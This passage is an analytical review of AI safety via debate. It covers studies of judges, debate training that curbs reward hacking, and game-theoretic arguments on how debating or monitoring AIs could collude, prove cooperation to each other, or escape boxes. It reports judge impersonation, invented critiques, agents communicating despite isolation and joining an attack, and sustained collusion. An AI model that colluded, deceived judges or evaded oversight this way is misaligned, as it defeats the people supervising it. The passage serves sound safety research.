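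The 16-point gain overstates the effect of debate, because the people who saw debates happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. They finished only about 9 points above the consultancy group. With roughly 100 people in each of the five conditions, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The study therefore adds less support to Rahman's result than its headline figures suggest.

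Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of groups of judges, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, against 61% for all judges. Developers could use confidence ratings to set aside doubtful verdicts, unless debaters learn to make judges confident in false ones.

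### When one side has better rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far style alone can move a verdict. They asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and name the culprit, with a bonus for a correct answer. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to be longer, fuller of jargon, more fallacious or more reliant on a strong first impression. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show that any one of the four techniques worked by itself.

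The design probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged. No opponent could point out a new fallacy, which debate relies on opponents to do. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. This selection is somewhat realistic, because training on a judge's verdicts also selects for whatever sways the judge.

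### Weaker models as judges

Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers will want a weaker AI to do much of the judging. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped human judges, but this benefit mostly did not extend to AI judges. When the researchers did not tell the AI judges what to believe beforehand, debate clearly helped only one of five commercial models, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

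Rahman and colleagues had found that AI judges were 69.8% accurate after debates, about the same as people. Their accuracy was higher, at 78.5%, when the researchers prompted the models to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Unlike Carro's debaters, Rahman's had reference sources to cite. The commercial models that judged Carro's debates also already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and least when it has to change an existing belief.

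They also put AI judges on panels, gave some of them false beliefs, and had them discuss the case after a debate. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone correct judge switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone incorrect judges switched more often than lone correct ones. Several copies of one judge therefore give little protection against an error they share.

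Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help a weak AI judge. In their experiments, the judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A critic stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. They compared debate with open consultancy, which, unlike the usual baseline, doesn't force an AI to argue for something false.

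Debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and had no effect in the other two. Where it helped, scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to summarise.

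The condition is plausible, but five pairings can't establish it, and they don't show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more. Elasky's critic can agree with the solution and gains nothing from opposing it, so the experiment supports asking for an expert second opinion more directly than it supports setting two AIs against each other.

A cooperative format may suit the weakest judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus for the judge to check. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges, who could apparently learn something from the conflict that the weakest could not.

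*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested oversight in four games, including debate, while varying the relative strength of the two sides. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but that success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. The human judges in their study don't fit this pattern well, since they presumably knew far less than the debaters and still benefited. A person and a small language model may both be weak judges of a technical claim, but for different reasons.

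### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments prompt existing models to debate. Training models to win, as Irving and colleagues proposed, puts much more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and judged whether each answer was right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

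In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge rates it. In the debate version, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. One model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times, and each player's score is its share of the votes. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. When Bob was included, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them.

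Two percentage points is a small improvement, and Kenton and colleagues reasonably care more about the stability. Developers without correct answers to compare against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

The success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this, but they also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

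A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solutions improved, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this grew worse as training continued. Wells and colleagues used smaller models and easier problems, which their model could mostly solve from the start, and they limited how long it could reason. Any of these differences might explain why the results differ. For example, if a solver is nearly always right, a critic has little to report honestly and can earn reward only by inventing faults.

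Critics in the DeepMind experiment also invented faults when the judge was weak enough. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob, the critic, then made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

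This may explain why studies disagree about rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from a rebuttal when the judge was at normal strength, and Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave almost all the benefit of a longer exchange. In both cases, the judge could probably assess the critique without help. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

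Arcadia Alignment approximated the effect of training without changing any model. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers then calculated which solutions would win if each side could submit the best of several attempts. Picking solutions by the judge's rating alone lowered their accuracy on programming problems, and adding a critic prevented this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one.

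This evidence suggests that a fixed, untrained critic would be enough, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. One possible explanation is that Arcadia's method can only choose among solutions a model would already write for a given question, while reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may never learn to expose such a trick. Kenton and colleagues also found that skill in exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill in mathematics, which supports this explanation.

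### Known answers and assigned roles

Researchers need an answer key to score a debate, so they choose questions that somebody can already settle. The DeepMind judge could solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems alone. Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to resist on those questions. The tasks are also short. Debaters in Carro's study had 100 words per turn and argued about single facts, so they had no room to build an obfuscated argument.

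In most two-debater studies, a prompt assigns one debater the false answer. Developers have generally trained these models to be truthful, and they can lie half-heartedly. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to a consistent position, because otherwise both might have ended up arguing for the same position in different words. Part of the honest side's advantage may come from the dishonest side's lack of practice or commitment, and a debater with its own reasons to deceive might do better.

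Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing an AI with bad aims. They prompted Alice to give wrong answers, but training for reward soon led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. This shows that reward can override an instruction, but not that it can remove a goal. A model that performs well in training to serve a later aim, as Carlsmith described, could earn the same scores. When Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a similar instruction and weakened the judge, he kept inventing errors until the end of training because the judge kept rewarding him for it.

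## How two opponents can come to cooperate

Debate works only if each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Under a zero-sum score, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to bargain over if the score is all they care about. But an AI may also care about outcomes that the designers don't score. If both debaters would do better overall by not exposing each other's mistakes, they have a reason to collude against the people who set them to check each other.

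### Outcomes that suit both sides

Suppose Alice expects a score of v if she debates as well as she can, and Bob expects −v. Any scored outcome worth more than v to Alice is worth less than −v to Bob, so they can't both prefer it to the debate. But they would both prefer an unscored outcome worth more than v to Alice and more than −v to Bob, if they could bring one about.

Rules that would improve a discussion between people can create a common interest too. The researcher Vojta Kovarik considered penalising both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively. Suppose Bob has an even chance of winning and notices a fatal flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he points it out, there is a 10% chance that he only confuses the judge, and otherwise his chance of winning rises to 55%. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, speaking up earns him an average of

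0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09,

against 0 for silence. If a confused judge costs each debater a point, the average drops to −0.01 and Bob does better to keep the flaw to himself.

Even a zero-sum score doesn't guarantee that the debaters have opposite goals, because training may teach them to value something that only accompanied winning. One commenter on Kovarik's argument imagined two AIs that each want a high voltage on a wire in their own circuitry. The judge rewards the winner with a pulse down its wire, so the AIs behave as perfect opponents in ordinary debates. But both would get far more of what they want if they persuaded the judge to connect the two wires to a power supply.

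Kovarik accepted that this would be serious, but he considered it a separate problem, since a single AI could also persuade its operator to rewire it. He thought designers who count on one debater to block the other's escape have already made a mistake. That seems right, but it greatly narrows what debate can do. Debate helps people judge the answers of AIs that already want only to win by argument, but it gives no reason to trust AIs whose goals nobody knows.

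### Opposite goals and different beliefs

Two AIs with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Suppose they could talk the judge into running a program that settles a disputed point of physics and then hands victory to whichever AI was right. Victory is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. A gives its own view a probability of 0.9, while B gives A's view only 0.1. Then

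A expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

B expects 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

Both AIs want the program to run because each expects to gain from it. One of them must be wrong, but the judge may have lost control of the scoring by the time the mistake becomes clear.

This kind of bargain is fragile because B's eagerness is evidence that A may be wrong, and an able A would take that into account. The bargain survives only if A and B still disagree after learning each other's beliefs, which requires different starting assumptions as well as different information. Kovarik expected both debaters to be copies of one model, and copies would rarely differ in this way. Hudson's joint scoring of two predictors also works better when they share information. But copies can cooperate for another reason.

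### Repeated games

Suppose two AIs review each other's research in a long series of debates, and each has hidden something in its work that serves its own goals. In each debate, an AI can cooperate by keeping quiet about its partner's sabotage or betray the partner by exposing it. If one betrays and the other keeps quiet, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both keep quiet, each gets 3, and if both betray, each gets 1. These figures include whatever the AIs hope to gain from the sabotage, so they needn't add up to zero even though the debate scores do.

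Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, betrayal pays more whatever the partner does, yet both AIs do better if both keep quiet. Repetition can change the result. Suppose each AI keeps quiet until the other betrays it and then betrays in every later round. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an AI gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping quiet forever is worth

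3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ),

while betraying now and facing retaliation ever after is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Keeping quiet is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, silence is worth 30 and betrayal 14, but when δ is 0.2, betrayal is worth more, at 5.25 compared with 3.75 for silence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) starts from this kind of model, in which self-interested agents can collude without an agreement or shared goals, and asks which human safeguards against collusion might also work for AIs.

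A myopic AI gives later rounds no weight (δ = 0), so it exposes its partner for a payoff of 5 rather than cooperating for 3. This is a good reason to combine debate with a short horizon, if training can produce one.

Clearing the AIs' memory between debates may also matter. In experiments with language-model agents, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion outlasted the incentive that had started it. If the incentive remained, replacing one of the agents didn't help, because collusion formed again around those that stayed. The collusion persisted through the agents' memory of past interactions, and even part of that memory could be enough to sustain it. Addressing the cause was more promising. The agents had begun accepting faulty work under a rule they couldn't satisfy. When the researchers told them that the complete logs could be sent after all, they accepted faulty work in only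 2 of 135 cases.

### Copies of one model

Myopia doesn't stop two copies of a model from cooperating, because they may not need future rounds to do so. If they play a single round with the same payoffs, and each knows that the other is the same model in the same situation, each may reason that they will both make the same choice. Only two outcomes then seem possible, 3 each if both keep quiet or 1 each if neither does, so each keeps quiet.

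The match needn't be perfect. If an AI thinks the other will choose as it does with probability q, whichever way it chooses, keeping quiet is worth 3q on average and betrayal is worth

q + 5(1 − q).

Keeping quiet is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The calculation does not include the weight on the future. The agent that refrained from pressing the reward button reasoned the same way.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. An AI that considers only what its own choice causes will betray its copy, since its choice doesn't change what the copy does. Nobody knows how to train a capable model to reason this way reliably. Irving and colleagues' debate proposal has an AI play against itself, so the usual design puts exact copies on opposite sides. The copies still gain nothing by cooperating over the debate score, which adds up to zero whatever they do, so they need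 a common interest outside it to have a reason to cooperate.

### Programs that can read each other

AIs that aren't copies could also cooperate in a single round if each could read the other's program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that receive each other's source code and then choose once whether to cooperate. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. It never cooperates with a program that betrays it, but two CliqueBots betray each other if their code differs even trivially. A program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with programs written differently, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

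FairBot instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

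1. If A has a proof, the second program will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so both would then be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

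As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely betray such a program. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the other program would betray one that always betrays.

| Program | With a copy of itself | With FairBot | With a program that always cooperates |
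|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Both cooperate | Both betray | CliqueBot betrays |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | PrudentBot betrays |

Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot with a limited search behaves the same way if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) focuses on such limited programs.

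*Proof of Collusion*, an online post that presents its arguments as unfinished, applies the idea to debate. Two AIs trained towards quite different goals could each prove to the other that it will keep a secret bargain, then pretend to debate. The proofs would be enormous, but cryptographers know ways to check a long proof by sampling a few bits, and to prove a fact without revealing anything else. Training the debaters towards different goals would then not prevent them from colluding.

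Nisan Stiennon, who commented on a draft, pointed out that an AI could write a trustworthy program, display it as its own source code, win the other AI's cooperation and then betray it. To prevent this, an AI would have to prove that the displayed program is the one actually running. The post suggests that secure hardware and audits of chip factories might help. In a debate, however, the developers control the hardware, and they have no reason to help the AIs prove this.

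Nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave, and another commenter expected the tools for doing so to arrive too late to matter. If AIs had such tools, people could presumably use the same methods to check the debaters for sabotage. For current systems, copies of the same AI seem the more pressing worry, because two copies can know they are alike without proving anything.

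### Whether many AIs would collude

Eric Drexler, who proposed building advanced AI from many separate services, thinks researchers have given up on checks and balances between AIs too easily. He lists circumstances that make collusion easier or harder.

| Circumstance | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that must take part | There are few | There are many |
| One AI refuses | The others can carry on | The plan fails |
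| Similarity | They share histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two can exchange messages | Messages pass only through a few narrow channels |
| Decisions | They repeat, and others can see them | Each AI moves once, and others see little |
| Knowledge | All of them know these circumstances | They have no shared picture of the situation |

Drexler argues that good engineering often leads to conditions that make collusion harder anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers has reason to ask several different systems for proposals, give the results to different critics and use fixed models that remember nothing from one problem to the next. An ordinary debate meets only some of these conditions. One honest debater is enough to prevent collusion, and developers can erase the transcript afterwards. But there are only two debaters, they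 are usually copies of each other, and each knows what kind of system it faces.

Adding critics helps only if they decide independently. Suppose each critic stays silent about a hidden flaw with probability 0.9. Ten independent critics all stay silent about 35% of the time, and twenty all stay silent about 12% of the time. Ten copies that always decide alike stay silent 90% of the time, the same as one critic. Drexler accepts that developers should often count copies as a single source. He adds that developers can deny copies a shared clock, limit their messages, and rerun them from a saved state to check their answers.

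Other commenters doubted that developers could arrange enough diversity. Language models learn from much the same text, so systems built separately may still know the same things and reason alike. One commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that a larger conspiracy also has more people who might give it away. Which point applies depends on whether the plot needs everyone to take part or only a sufficient number, the second circumstance in Drexler's list.

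Drexler needs only one useful arrangement in which sufficiently capable AIs don't collude, because his opponents hold that they always will. Showing that a particular arrangement fails therefore doesn't refute him. But he also has to show that people can recognise a good arrangement before they rely on it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) takes a step in that direction with a mathematical framework for deciding when a group of agents acts like a single agent with its own goal. Under certain conditions, people can use it to rule this out. The paper suggests debate as a possible application, but this is some way from a test that developers could run on large models.

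### The case that able AIs will cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the other side in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*. They imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who stay in power because the sociopaths are divided into warring factions. The children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This may work for a while, but once the sociopaths can seize the chest, they no longer need to report plots to get a share of it.

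Yudkowsky and Soares add that a monitor has to be clever enough to see through every trick of the AI it watches, but not so clever that people need to worry about the monitor. They also expect the pressure to collude to be strongest when the AIs' work matters most. If people use untrusted AIs to work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, success would end those AIs' chances of getting what they want.

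Whether an AI reports a plot or joins it can depend on how likely other AIs are to join. Suppose an AI gets 1 for reporting a plot, 1,000 for a successful takeover, and nothing for a failed one. It does better to join if the plot has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Suppose also that the plot succeeds only if ten other AIs all join, and each joins independently with probability 0.5. The chance that all ten join is 1 in 1,024, so joining has an expected value of about 0.98 and the AI reports the plot. If each joins with probability 0.9, the expected value of joining rises to about 349 and the AI joins.

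Drexler's conditions lower the chance that everyone joins, and could lower it enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to find a way to raise it again, since all of them would gain. A critic of Drexler thought it arrogant to assume that people could make twenty much smarter AIs betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. A short horizon instead reduces the payoff from a takeover, the 1,000 in the comparison, because an AI that cares only about the present episode gets little from a takeover that would take longer.

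The same critic conceded that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them that would protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could still excel at bounded tasks, such as engineering design and testing defences against simulated attackers, and that people could use them to build strong defences in advance. The critic would rather have an AI that thinks about a single engineering problem and never about minds. AIs built to catch one another lying have to become experts on deception. Debate requires that expertise, which is a drawback even if the debaters never collude.

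METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although their developers had meant to isolate them. About 700 took part in an attack on another company, and some risked failing at their own tasks to help the group. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports a separate case of unsanctioned cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that current models can already exchange messages that people don't notice.

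These agents shared an objective rather than competing, so their behaviour doesn't show that debaters would collude. It does count against two assumptions designers might make: that agents isolated on paper are isolated in practice, and that an agent scored individually won't give up some of its own prospects for others like it. So designers can't take Drexler's narrow channels for granted. Having many agents gave little protection, because the attack could go ahead without those that stayed out.

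### Giving the models opposite jobs

*A Proposal for AI Alignment* proposes giving several models opposed rewards to make collusion impossible. A model called the Agent does the work. The Police earns a reward when it gets the Agent punished for bad behaviour, and the Defendant earns one when it gets the Agent rewarded for acceptable behaviour. If these two disagree, a Judge decides, and the one it rejects is punished. The Judge is a trained classifier at first, and a person takes over once disagreements become rarer.

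Harmful work can get past this system without any plot. Suppose winning a ruling is worth 1 to the Police, losing one is worth −1, and raising no objection is worth 0. The Police then does best to object only when it thinks the Judge is more likely than not to agree. If an output is harmful but the Judge would recognise the harm only 40% of the time, an objection is worth

0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2,

and the Police lets the output pass.

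The rewards aren't fully opposed either. If the Judge clears the Agent, the Agent and the Defendant gain 1 each and the Police loses 1, for a total of 1. If the Judge convicts the Agent, the total is −1. Clearing the Agent could therefore leave all three models better off than convicting it, if the Agent and the Defendant could compensate the Police.

In the comments on *A Proposal for AI Alignment*, one reader suggested that all the models might come to prefer a truce, with no rewards or punishments, to preserve themselves. The author replied that training would instil habits that work against a truce, because models don't necessarily pursue reward as such. But that reply undermines the original argument, because if models don't pursue reward, giving them opposite rewards doesn't show that their goals are opposite.

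The same reader objected that anyone who could build a trustworthy Judge could use the same method on the Agent and do without the rest. The author answered this objection better, explaining that the Judge is a person and that the other models reduce the number of outputs that person has to review. On this reading, the proposal saves labour but doesn't let people supervise work they can't assess.

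It also assumes that a small difference in ability between the models is harmless because misconduct is easier to spot than to commit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives reason to doubt this. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Their program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and beat it 97% of the time. An Agent might likewise find a blind spot in a Police model that is more capable overall, and would then not need its cooperation.

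### Asking boxed AIs to inspect each other

In another proposal, two teams each build an AI and keep it in a box. Each AI reads the other's source code and reports whether the other shares human values, and a panel of experts decides whether to believe each report. An AI that fails the inspection faces destruction. If both pass, a random draw selects one to survive, and the loser has a last chance to expose the winner. To encourage honesty, any AI that faces destruction but has convincingly exposed its rival gets a 2% chance of release.

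The proposal's author tested it on two AIs with unrelated harmful goals. Each values its own survival at 10²⁰, the other's survival at −10¹⁰ and the destruction of both at 0. If each vouches for the other, each has an even chance of survival, worth about 5 × 10¹⁹. Exposing the rival brings only a 2% chance of survival, worth 2 × 10¹⁸. Vouching looks 25 times better, but once one AI has been chosen to survive, the other gains nothing by staying silent. It would expose the winner to get its 2% chance, and if both AIs foresee this, they can't rely on each other's silence.

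The AIs can repair the bargain by agreeing beforehand that the survivor will devote half of all resources to the other's goal. If half the resources are worth half as much, the loser expects 5 × 10¹⁹ from keeping quiet and 2 × 10¹⁸ from talking, so it keeps quiet. The loser must trust the survivor to honour the deal after the loser is gone. The inspection helps build this trust by giving each AI the other's source code, which FairBot needs. The author at first expected the AIs to expose each other but came to think the bargain more likely.

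One countermeasure is to have temporary copies carry out the inspection, then erase everything known about the loser. A survivor that doesn't know what its partner wanted can't do much to bring it about. But the people who built the losing AI would remember at least some of its design, and the panel would want to keep its report. The author saw most value in the case where one of the two AIs shares human values. That AI could explain what went wrong with the other. If the other falsely accused it in return, both would probably be destroyed, and people would survive but have no AI they could use.

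For anyone who thinks an escaped AI would kill everybody, the incentive's 2% chance of release is a 2% chance of extinction. The incentive also gives an AI no reason to change its behaviour if it doubts that people would keep the promise.

### Why Cohen wants a box around the judge

Debaters can be dangerous even if they never cooperate. Cohen, who designed the boxed agent BoMAI, argued in *The “AI Debate” Debate* that each debater has an incentive to trick the judge into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favour. Its opponent would try to stop this, but has the same incentive.

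He compared the debaters with two basketball players who shoot at one hoop from opposite sides. Their balls may keep colliding above it, but if both players are good enough, one will eventually score. If each debater's opponent foils nine dangerous attempts in ten, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is about 88%.

A short horizon would reduce the danger. Cohen thought an AI trying only to influence the next reply would almost certainly never construct a catastrophic argument, but one planning many replies ahead very likely would. Developers could start with a short horizon and lengthen it until the debates became useful. He called this the tiptoe approach, but warned that the dangerous length may differ from topic to topic. A debate about how to stop hostile AIs could be especially risky.

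One commenter doubted that even a single step was safe. An AI that saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of its operators going on holiday before replying might write a message that served its purpose in the ordinary case and also started a hostile program that could control the keyboard while they were away, if some message would do both. Cohen answered that an AI limited to one word per step couldn't write such a program. The commenter agreed, but both thought an AI that limited would be useless. Debates might become useful at a shorter horizon than the one at which they become dangerous, but nobody has measured either horizon.

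Cohen's solution is to put the judge in a sealed room like BoMAI's and end the debate when the judge leaves. This would also remove much of what two debaters could gain by colluding, provided they care about nothing beyond the episode.

Christiano thought that protecting operators from the debating AIs was too narrow an aim. He argued that if an AI could easily kill its operators to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed them already to take their money. He thought debate has to produce honest answers as good as a hostile AI's, because otherwise people can't use them to defend themselves against one. He also thought that preventing hostile behaviour in training depends on overseers as capable as the AI being trained.

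Cohen replied that the leading one or two projects might be months ahead of everyone else, perhaps more than a year. During that lead, the main danger would come from their own AI, and they would have time to run it carefully in a box. Christiano expected many other groups to have very valuable systems well before anyone reached that point. Cohen became less confident after this exchange and concluded that researchers should prepare separate plans for the two situations.
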